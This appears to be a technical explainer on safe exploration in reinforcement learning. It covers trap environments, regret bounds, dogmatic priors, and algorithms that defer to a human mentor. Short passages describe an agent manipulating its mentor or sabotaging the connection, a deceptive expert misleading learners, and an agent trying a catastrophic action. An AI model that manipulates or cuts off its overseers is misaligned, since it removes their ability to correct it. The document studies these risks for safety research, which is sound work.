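There are two possible environments, one with Heaven behind the left button and one with Heaven behind the right. The agent has seen nothing before its first press, so it presses left with the same probability p in both. Over m steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)m if Heaven is on the left and pm if it is on the right. These add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly m/2 in both environments, and no policy has lower worst-case regret.

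An agent that knows its environment presses the correct button and has no regret. Knowing which button is correct takes only one bit of information and raises expected reward by m/2 over choosing at random. An agent without that bit can't learn it in time by exploring, because the press that reveals the answer also determines the agent's future.

Adding a safe option reduces the loss but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a third button pays 0.8 per step and changes nothing. In both environments, an agent that always presses it earns 0.2 less per step than it would in Heaven, so its regret still grows in proportion to m.

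### How theory keeps such cases out

Many results rely on the agent being able to start again. If the environment resets every 100 steps, an agent that presses the wrong button loses at most 100 steps' worth of reward, and it never has to press that button again. But this assumes that no damage outlasts an episode. Plaut and colleagues point out that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

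Other results assume a communicating environment, where the agent can always get back to any state it has left. The limit on regret then depends on how long getting back takes. Leike cites a regret bound on the order of dS√(Am) after m steps, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and d is the diameter, roughly the number of steps needed to get between the two states farthest apart. With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound falls below the trivial limit of m after about 40,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. If one kind of breakdown takes 10,000 steps to repair, raising the diameter to about 10,000, the bound falls below m only after about 40 billion steps. A mistake that is very slow to undo therefore weakens the guarantee almost as much as one that can't be undone.

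*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) relaxes the assumption to allow for states the agent can't reach. These are less dangerous than traps, which the agent can't leave. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they assume the best about whatever they haven't tried. If the designer's list of states includes some that the agent can't reach, such an algorithm may keep trying to reach them. The paper's algorithm, TUCRL, eventually stops trying and keeps its regret over m steps to the order of √m. It requires the agent to start in a part of the environment where every state can be reached from every other.

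Leike uses a different condition, recoverability. Suppose one agent behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the optimal policy, while another behaves optimally from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference in the value they can expect from then on shrinks to zero as t grows. This usually requires an agent that becomes more patient over time. An agent that takes a 50-step detour without reward loses about 40 per cent of the achievable value at a discount factor of 0.99, but only half a per cent at 0.9999. With a constant discount factor, it loses the same share however late the detour comes, so even an environment without traps can fail the condition.

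The remaining option is to change the definition of success. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares the agent only with the best policy from its present position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a class, the difference between the value it achieves and the best value still achievable goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this difference goes to zero on average over time, which lets it explore forever as long as it does so less and less often.

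Under asymptotic optimality, an agent in Hell is performing optimally, since no policy would do better there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) concedes that even an agent that destroys itself on its first step meets this criterion, but defends it as requiring the agent to make the best of whatever situation it is in. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents demonstration software for agents of this kind, calls the criterion a poor measure in general environments.

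Some researchers instead give the agent the missing knowledge. Plaut and colleagues describe work in which the agent knows in advance exactly which actions cause catastrophe, or knows one entirely safe policy. This again assumes that the agent knows its environment, but only the part where ignorance is most dangerous. In their own work, Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor.

### Why trying everything ends in destruction

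An asymptotically optimal agent may fall into traps without violating the definition. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that in many environments it can hardly avoid doing so. They make two assumptions:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These include environments with traps, and nothing restarts.
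2. The true environment contains no Heaven. Whatever the agent does, its value never approaches the maximum.

Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability one, either happen or stop being accessible. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

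Imagine a robot that passes a ledge every day. Each time it steps onto the ledge, it falls and breaks with probability 1 in 1,000. Suppose it has stepped there five times, gained nothing, and will never do it again. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There is another computable environment that has behaved identically so far, but in which a sixth step onto the ledge brings the maximum reward forever. Nothing the robot has seen counts against it.
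2. In that environment, the best available value is 1 each time the robot passes the ledge. The robot walks past, and because it lives exactly as it does in the true environment, its own value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't vanish.
3. So the robot is not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the first assumption.
4. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of steps onto the ledge, so the robot goes back infinitely often.
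5. Its chance of surviving n visits is at most 0.999ⁿ. That is 37 per cent after 1,000 visits and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000.

Cohen and colleagues use induction to extend this to plans of any length. They also prove a version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. This version covers dangers that come up in at least a fixed share of situations.

One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test such a possibility.

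The second assumption matters less than it seems to. Researchers have designed several agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues discuss the three they find most interesting: one that uses Thompson sampling, and two, BayesExp and Inq, that explore when they expect to learn enough from it. All three try everything, even where a Heaven exists. Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

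However, the theorem puts no limit on how long it takes before the agent is destroyed or incapacitated. A robot that went onto the ledge only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would still go back infinitely often, yet its total risk of falling by step one billion would be about 0.9 per cent. The theorem also doesn't apply to a danger that the agent meets only once, as in Heaven or Hell itself. And if someone puts a fence along the ledge so that the robot can no longer fall, the robot counts as incapacitated, although it has lost nothing of value. Cohen and colleagues accept that "incapacitated" wouldn't suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself anyway, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could become unable to destroy itself only by losing much of its normal capacity.

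More importantly, the proof depends on how strong a guarantee the agent seeks. It requires environments in which the sixth visit to the ledge leads to Heaven although the first five did not. An agent that assumes the same action in the same circumstances always has the same odds of each outcome can exclude most of these environments and stop after a reasonable number of tries. It will still be destroyed if a single try is deadly, but it doesn't have to keep going back. An agent that seeks a high expected reward, without requiring a guarantee for every computable environment, may never step onto the ledge.

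### Maximising expected reward under a prior

With the three buttons, a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward takes the safe 0.8 unless it thinks another button has a probability above 0.8 of leading to Heaven. It may be wrong, and it has no guarantee in either environment, but it doesn't have to try a button just because it might lead to Heaven.

Cohen and colleagues describe a case where such an agent stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that 1 means full reward on every step. At the very start, the second action has a 0.25 probability of giving 1 immediately, and trying it is worth about 0.59 in total, so it is worth trying. But suppose the agent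 tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it always gives 0 is now 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent takes the 0.5 from then on. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent never finds out. Cohen and colleagues still consider it reasonable to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth it.

Whether it is reasonable to avoid exploring depends on the prior, and Leike and Hutter show how bad a prior can be. Their "dogmatic prior" is built around a policy π, which can be any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "sort screws all day". The prior combines two hypotheses. The first is an ordinary mixture of all the possible environments. The second makes the same predictions as long as the agent follows π, but predicts that the agent will go to Hell the first time it does anything else. The second hypothesis gets 1/ε times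 as much weight as the first, where ε is a small number.

Suppose ε is 0.01. The agent then gives the threat of Hell a probability of about 99 per cent. Doing anything other than sorting screws is worth at most 1, and only if the threat is false, which has a probability of just under 1 per cent, so its expected value is below 0.01. If sorting screws gives a reward of 0.02 per step, the agent sorts screws. Both hypotheses predict the same observations while it does so, so nothing it observes changes the 99 per cent. It would stop sorting only if it expected its reward to fall to about 0.01 or less.

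A dogmatic prior can stop an agent from exploring even though it follows the usual advice for avoiding a bad prior, which is to give every possibility some weight. The agent learns to predict the results of sorting screws accurately, but its belief in a trap is enough to stop it from testing whether the trap exists, even if the true environment contains none. Leike and Hutter point out that in a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep a Bayesian agent on any arm whose reward is above zero.

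An agent can have a dogmatic prior even if nobody meant to give it one. Leike and Hutter's results mainly concern AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal Bayesian agent, whose prior is meant to be neutral. It gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine. For pure prediction the choice hardly matters, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter prove that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts, since some languages produce a dogmatic prior.

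"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" suggests that the programming languages that produce dogmatic priors are unnatural, but it gives no good test for this. One possible test is whether programs from an ordinary language can run in the new one with little extra code. A dogmatic language can pass this test, since with ε = 0.01 the extra code is at most seven bits. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the policy π, which is also short if π is simple, such as doing nothing. The test also requires choosing an ordinary language, which raises the same problem of deciding which languages are natural.

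The difficulty disappears if the agent is certain that there are no traps. Leike and Hutter mention an older result by Hutter for agents whose prior contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent eventually reaches every state whatever it does. If such an agent looks further and further ahead, maximising expected reward also makes it strongly asymptotically optimal. Where traps are possible, extra exploration can overcome a bad prior, as in BayesExp, but it can also lead the agent into a trap.

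### Priors that no agent can learn

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of agents for AI alignment, describes the effect of traps in terms of learnability. A prior over environments is learnable if some algorithm's regret per step, averaged over the environments and weighted by their probabilities, approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient (as its discount factor approaches 1).

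If Heaven is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the prior isn't learnable. Every policy has an average regret of one half per step, and a more patient agent does no better because Hell lasts forever. Kosoy's general point is that a prior with traps will usually be unlearnable for the same reason. An agent with an unlearnable prior can still do well. If it is 99 per cent sure that Heaven is on the left, it presses left and its average regret is 0.01, but the prior is still unlearnable because no policy can get the regret any lower.

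Some priors that contain traps are learnable, because the agent can find out about a trap without entering it. For example, if each door has a window, a robot can look for a lock before it goes in. Kosoy has proposed a cautious procedure for such cases. The agent starts with the actions that are safe under every hypothesis it considers, and learns what it can from them. This may rule out some hypotheses and show that more actions are safe, which the agent can then take as well. The agent repeats this until it has either discovered enough safe actions to find an optimal policy or gotten stuck.

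For priors that aren't learnable, the natural goal is to maximise expected reward. But finding the policy that does so exactly is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists believe there is none. Kosoy therefore thinks the central question is which natural approximations a computer could find efficiently. According to Kosoy, checking whether a prior is learnable is also NP-hard.

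Learnability also depends on whether we treat uncertainty as the agent's ignorance or as chance in the environment. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides, after the agent has pressed a button, which button leads to Heaven. There is now only one environment, and every policy is optimal in it. Regret is zero, though the agent ends up in Hell just as often as before. So an agent that knows its environment perfectly can still run a large risk of disaster, and a bound on regret doesn't bound that risk.

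### Whether our own environment is favourable

People explore all the time, and humanity has survived. Parents teach their children about many dangers, and evolution has instilled a fear of some other dangers, but this doesn't explain how earlier generations and other species survived while that knowledge was accumulating. Kosoy hypothesises that our environment is favourable because it is hard for one person or a small group to lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. On this view, human history resembles learning with resets, where each life is an episode.

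One formal approach starts from a baseline policy that seldom falls into traps, such as ordinary human behaviour, and limits how far the agent may depart from it. In a simple version, the baseline has at most a one-in-a-million chance of entering a trap on any step, whatever the situation. If the agent never makes any action more than ten times as likely as the baseline does, its risk is at most one in 100,000 per step. This bound relies entirely on the assumption about the baseline, so the agent does not need to know where the traps are.

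Kosoy has also suggested a layered version, with a series of learning algorithms, each more powerful than the last. The weakest can explore for some time with little risk, and each later one can do the same if it starts from what the previous one learned. Evolution, human societies and individual people might be such a series, and an advanced AI system might be the next member. The world is favourable in this sense if each new layer is safe to explore for an agent that has studied the earlier ones.

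In a published exchange with Kosoy, a critic objected that people avoid the worst traps by thinking, not by trial and error, since nobody had to start a nuclear war to learn that it would be a bad idea. Kosoy replied that "learning" covers any way of coping with an initially unknown environment, including reasoning from what was learned in earlier layers. On this view, we know enough about nuclear war to avoid it because we have explored less dangerous things.

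The critic then asked what happens if some doubt remains. Suppose an agent gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be good in the long run. An agent that uses Thompson sampling will act on that hypothesis in about one draw in 20, so if its beliefs don't change, the chance that it starts a war within 20 draws is 64 per cent. Kosoy expects a suitable algorithm to discard the hypothesis before acting on it, because the algorithm would begin with a policy suited to the more probable view that war is bad. That is plausible for this example, but it requires a different algorithm from plain Thompson sampling, and Kosoy only sketched one.

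Another objection is that, under the second law of thermodynamics, no one can strictly speaking return to an earlier state of the world, so an assumption that rules out all irreversible change would rule out our universe. Kosoy answers by defining a trap as an action that loses long-term value compared with the best available action. The eventual heat death of the universe is then not a trap, because no action avoids it.

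The hypothesis may also be empty, because for any learnable class of environments we could call the learning algorithm itself the baseline, and the class would then count as favourable. Kosoy acknowledges this and suggests restricting the baseline, for example to policies that need little computation. The idea that we always know enough about a danger by the time we meet it has a similar weakness, because it may mean only that our prior is learnable.

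The critic preferred to look for specific features that make our world forgiving. Most effects stay local, disturbances tend to die out, and many other agents are around to limit the damage any one of them does. Kosoy agreed that these principles were reasonable, and described several as special cases of a more general one, that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power to it. This condition is least likely to hold for a very capable agent, which can cause effects that spread and that others can't contain. Kosoy similarly remarks that the hypothesis doesn't give an optimistic picture of our chances of surviving the risks from AI.

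## How to use a mentor to explore safely

An agent in the Heaven or Hell problem doesn't have to gamble if it has a mentor who knows which button is which. In practice, a mentor could be a surgeon who supervises a surgical robot or a driver who can take over from a self-driving car. At each step, the agent can act by itself or ask the mentor to choose the action. An agent that always asked would be as safe as the mentor, but it wouldn't save anyone any work. Researchers have therefore designed agents that ask less and less often and still avoid traps.

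### Delegating when an action might be a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) considers an agent that knows the reward of each state but not the transition function T. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis pairs a possible T with a description of how the mentor would behave. When the agent delegates a step, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent observes the action and its result.

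Kosoy requires the mentor to be "sane". A sane mentor never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and so never enters a trap. In every state, a sane mentor also takes one of the best long-run actions with a probability above some number ε. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws one hypothesis by Thompson sampling and adopts the best policy for it.
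2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would never take that action here according to any remaining hypothesis. If so, the action might be a trap, and the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs on everything it observes, including the mentor's choices.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The robot is in the hall again, with the workshop behind one door and the locking storeroom behind the other, and it considers both layouts equally likely. It believes that the mentor opens the workshop door one time in ten and otherwise waits. The robot randomly samples the hypothesis that the workshop is on the left, so it wants to go left. If the other hypothesis were true, the mentor would never go left, so the robot delegates to the mentor. After ten delegations on average, the mentor opens a door, and the robot learns where the workshop is.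 It can then go there every time, so it earns more reward than a mentor who mostly waits.

The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so it can expect to learn something each time. The total it can learn is limited by its initial uncertainty, which is ln N for N equally likely hypotheses. Kosoy uses this to show that the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N / (ηε).

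Without the threshold η, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the agent delegating. But the threshold may also lead the agent to discard the true hypothesis and then walk into a trap. Kosoy limits the probability of discarding it to η(N − 1). With ten hypotheses and ε = 0.1, raising η from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the bound on delegations from about 23,000 to 2,300, ignoring constant factors, but raises the limit on the probability of discarding the true hypothesis from 0.9 to 9 per cent.

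If η and the interval length are chosen to suit the discount factor, total regret is at most on the order of h^(3/4), where h is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and the number of delegations grows only as h^(1/4). For a horizon of a million steps, h^(3/4) is about 32,000 and h^(1/4) is about 32. These figures leave out factors that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that each lose one step's reward, the regret bound is informative only for horizons above about 64 million steps.

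### A mentor who also knows the reward function

In Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward function, and the mentor knows both. This is a special case of the assistance game in which the robot also has to learn T. The agent never sees a reward, so it must infer from the mentor's choices which actions are good as well as which are safe. The mentor must therefore choose better actions more often than worse ones, and almost never choose very bad ones.

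Kosoy illustrates this with three actions. The first leads to a trap with no reward forever, the second gives no reward for the current step, and the third gives a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know which is which. With a horizon of h steps, it delegates to the mentor for on the order of h^(2/3) steps, then always repeats the mentor's most frequent choice. For a horizon of a million steps, that means about 10,000 delegations, ignoring constants. The mentor may pick the second action almost half the time, and so earn only about half the possible reward, while the agent earns nearly all of it. But the mentor's probability of choosing the trap has to be smaller than roughly e^(−10,000).

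*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) relaxes this requirement by letting the agent see its rewards. The mentor then only has to be sane, but the regret bound rises from order h^(2/3) to h^(3/4), or from 10,000 to 32,000 for a million steps. Kosoy calls even this weaker requirement unrealistic for people, because it assumes the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe.

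Both earlier versions allow for corrupt states, in which the mentor's choices are meaningless, for instance because the agent has manipulated the mentor or someone has sabotaged the connection. The agent can learn to avoid these states because an uncorrupted mentor avoids them. In the inverse version, the mentor must behave as if the agent would act as badly as possible after any corruption. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, since by then the agent may know enough to detect the corruption and continue without help.

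### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, also propose an agent that avoids this result by aiming for less. Their agent, Mentee, lets the mentor do all its exploring and tries to do at least as well as the mentor. Its hypotheses cover every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It works in four steps:

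1. Mentee updates its beliefs about the environment on every step, and its beliefs about the mentor's policy whenever the mentor acts.
2. It calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor took over for one step, two steps, and so on.
3. It combines these amounts into a probability and defers to the mentor with that probability. Longer stretches count for less, but Mentee includes them because some facts show up only after several steps in a row.
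4. If it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and can't keep learning large amounts forever. They also prove that Mentee's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's. Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee compares policies only from the agent's present position, so it still holds if Mentee has entered a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe and that Mentee might still destroy itself while pursuing reward.

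Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares dispensed a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every step after the agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also did better than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps.

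The other agents had no mentor and were designed to try everything, so it isn't surprising that they did worse. Mentee's prior also helped. For each square, it gave equal probability to an empty space, a wall, a dispenser and a trap. An unvisited square therefore had a one in four chance of being a trap, which would lose Mentee 30 reward per step forever. That risk was enough to keep Mentee away until the mentor had been there. With a more optimistic prior, Mentee might have explored by itself.

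Mentee's beliefs about the mentor and about the environment are independent, so it doesn't take the mentor's avoidance of a square as evidence of a trap. In Kosoy's algorithms, each hypothesis links the mentor's behaviour to T, so the agent can learn that an action is safe just by seeing the mentor choose it.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

A one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per step gives a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a million steps. An agent in a dangerous environment therefore needs more than a small average loss. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each step to get an overall chance. They want the difference between the agent's overall chance and the mentor's to shrink to zero as the number of steps grows. The agent sees neither rewards nor risks, and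 learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

The main assumption is local generalisation. An action that the mentor would take in a similar state must be almost as safe in the present state as the action the mentor would take here. The two actions' chances of avoiding catastrophe in the present state differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the states. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for an otherwise similar spot of 3.1 mm. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description that records only size violates the assumption, and a better description would place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or have the description itself, but it must be able to measure how far the present state is from states where it has already asked the mentor.

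Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption alone is not enough. If the agent asks the mentor on a shrinking share of its steps, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, they divide the possible states into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

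Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrongly about half the time in them, making about 450,000 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of simplicity. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the car ahead is closer than x" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two cars but not for the nearer. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary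 can force even the best learner to make. If the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is not, the states must also not concentrate too heavily in any small region.

Under these conditions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero as the number of steps grows. If a single number describes each state, the bounds over a million steps are about 0.01 on the extra risk and 100,000 on the number of questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

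### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent with a mentor could also earn high reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no restarts. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, even with infinitely many states. Their proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

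The first reduction starts with an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action and always sees the correct action afterwards. The new agent asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps and trains the learner only on those steps. If it asks on one step in 32, it notices on average only one in 32 of its mistakes, so on average it makes up to 32 times as many mistakes as the ordinary learner.

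The second reduction limits the harm from the remaining mistakes. Before taking the action that the learner proposes, the agent checks whether the mentor, when asked earlier, chose the same action in a state within a set distance of the current one. If not, the agent asks the mentor for help. Otherwise it takes the action, and local generalisation keeps the harm from a mistake to at most L times that distance.

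The third reduction requires no change to the algorithm. Because the agent never observes what counts as a catastrophe, it behaves the same under every definition of one, and the guarantee covers all those definitions. Plaut and colleagues choose a definition that includes ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached. The agent's extra risk of being in such states is therefore small at every step, and being in one reduces reward by at most 1 per step. Regret is then at most the extra risk multiplied by the number of steps, plus a small amount for individual mistakes. This argument requires local generalisation to hold for T itself, so that the mentor's actions from similar states lead to similar probabilities for the next state.

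Suppose the agent acts for a million steps, one number between 0 and 1 describes each state, and L is 1. The mentor follows one of two known rules, so a learner that saw every answer would make at most one mistake. With Plaut and colleagues' settings, the agent asks the mentor at random on about 32,000 steps and treats states within 0.001 of each other as similar. It then makes about 32 mistakes, each with an extra risk of at most 0.001. The total extra risk is at most 0.032, so regret is at most about 32,000. The agent also asks about unfamiliar states, which adds at most a few thousand questions to the 32,000 random ones.

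### What each extra dimension costs

If n numbers describe a state and the agent acts for m steps, the general settings are m^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions and a distance of m^(−1/(n+1)). The number of mistakes is m divided by the number of questions, or m^(1/(2n+2)). Multiplying the mistakes by the distance and by m gives a regret on the order of m^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the same as the number of questions. For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms:

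| Numbers that describe a state (n) | Exponent | Bound on regret and on questions | Steps before the bound falls to one tenth of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10²² |

Both quantities grow more slowly than time in every row, but an agent that asks on more than half of its first million steps still relies heavily on its mentor. If the settings are changed to m^(2n/(2n+1)) random questions and a distance of m^(−2/(2n+1)), the same theorems give an exponent of 2n/(2n+1) for both regret and questions. This lowers the bound for a million steps to 10,000 in one dimension, but only to about 520,000 in ten.

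The bound is high mainly because of the number of dimensions, not the traps. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier result by Ortner and Ryabko, for environments where the agent can recover from every mistake, has the same exponent. They suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

### What the mentor has to know

None of these agents knows T at the start, but in each case the mentor must know enough about the environment to avoid its traps. This is much less than knowing T. A surgeon, for example, can avoid an artery without being able to state the probability of every outcome of every cut. One reason Kosoy gives for learning this knowledge from a person instead of writing it down is that much of it is intuitive and hard to formalise.

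| Method | What the mentor must do | Can the agent learn to do better than the mentor? | Environments covered | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Know T and the reward function; almost never enter a trap; favour better actions | Yes | Any on a countable list | Bayesian planning over the whole list |
| Kosoy's 2019 algorithm | Never enter a trap; sometimes take a best action | Yes, with a guarantee | Finitely many states and hypotheses | Exact beliefs about every hypothesis |
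| Cohen and colleagues' Mentee | Explore without causing harm | Yes, but with no guarantee | Any computable environment | Only approximations are possible |
| Plaut and colleagues' algorithm | Act safely and well, following a rule from a known class | No | Infinitely many states, with local generalisation | A weight for every policy in a very large set |

Plaut and colleagues' agent can't learn to surpass the mentor because it ignores rewards and only imitates. It also never estimates T, so it can become self-sufficient without learning its environment in the usual sense. Kosoy's agent and Mentee learn what their actions lead to and can use that knowledge to find better policies.

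The designer has to supply knowledge too. Kosoy's list of hypotheses must contain the true one, and Mentee's beliefs must include the mentor's actual policy. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they call building one a major open problem. The agent also has to approximate the class of possible mentor policies with a finite set, and the standard bound on the size of that set is about 10³⁸ policies for a VC dimension of 5 and a million steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

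### When the mentor is wrong

A sane mentor never enters a trap, and even a small chance of entering one matters if the agent delegates often. If that chance is one in a thousand on each delegated step, an agent that delegates 2,300 times has only a 10 per cent chance of avoiding every trap. Also, if the mentor takes a harmful action and the harm is slow to appear, Kosoy's agent will treat the mentor's choice as proof that the action is safe, and will discard the true hypothesis. An overcautious mentor does less damage. The agent may never try an excellent action that the mentor always avoids, but it loses only reward.

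Plaut and colleagues guarantee the agent's safety only relative to the mentor's. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per step has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million steps safely, and the agent in the one-dimensional example is guaranteed only about a 34 per cent chance. They write that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

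*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) compares how an expert's honest mistakes and deliberate deception affect agents that learn by Thompson sampling. A mistaken expert who chose at random among the suboptimal actions at worst failed to reduce the agents' regret. An adversarial expert could make them believe they were in a completely different world, which raised their regret above what it would have been with no expert.

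A mentor can also avoid a danger without recognising it. Some researchers have the mentor watch the agent and block risky actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this to Mentee if the mentor can recognise such actions, because it interferes less. But they expect that in complex environments, people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. A mentor who would never carry out such a sequence might still approve it.

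### When the mentor is slow or absent

All these algorithms assume that the mentor responds before the next step. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in five seconds, so a driver who needs that long to take over may be too late. Supervision may also become impractical as the number of AI systems grows.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe option to do nothing. On each step, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. It works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. If L is 1 and the policy earns 0.5 on a familiar input, it earns at least 0.2 at a distance of 0.3 from that input, but at a distance of 3 it could lose as much as 2.5.

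The agent learns nothing about the policy by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore tries the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and stops trying it wherever the evidence shows that the policy does harm. The region is larger if the agent will be used for longer, because it has more time to benefit from what it learns. Regret grows more slowly than time when inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, though the bound gets much worse as the number of dimensions rises.

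This kind of caution is sometimes necessary, because an agent that tries the policy on its first input, whatever that is, can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Caution is not enough if all the inputs are too far from the familiar ones. The agent then has no safe place to experiment, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time. The method also depends on a safe way to do nothing. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a surgical robot halfway through an operation may have no harmless option.

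### When the mentor is equally ignorant

In the inverse version, Kosoy formally models a mentor who may have only beliefs about the environment, and the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated. Kosoy proves that the agent learns to act almost as well as anyone could given the mentor's beliefs, and argues that we can't expect more, because no agent can guarantee a good result in cases like Heaven or Hell.

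Suppose the mentor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Heaven is behind the left button. If the mentor's beliefs are well calibrated and the agent has no other information, the agent's best choice is to press left, and it ends up in Hell 40 per cent of the time. Asking the mentor again doesn't change these odds.

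## How to judge whether a deployed AI system knows its environment

The agents that learn from a mentor are designed to start without knowing T. A deployed language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so whether it knows its environment is partly an empirical question. The answer depends first on what the model's actions can change.

### When the model only writes text

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the next state is that text with the token added. The transition function T gives this state a probability of 1 and every other state 0, so the model has nothing to learn about T.

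When a model learns from people's comparisons of its replies, researchers often treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action, after which the episode ends. This makes training a bandit problem in which only the reward function is unknown, and the model explores by trying different replies.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, 2025) study which replies a model should try. A model that always gives the same reply to a prompt collects no new information, however many rounds of comparisons its developers run. Their method favours unfamiliar replies by adding a bonus of 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the data already contain that reply to that prompt and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, a new reply gets a bonus of 1, and one that appears 99 times gets 0.1. They prove that regret over K rounds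 grows only as √K, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a general form of this rule when rewards are a weighted sum of known features.

Long replies almost never repeat, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so nearly every count would be zero. In practice, Bai and colleagues train a small neural network to estimate the counts.

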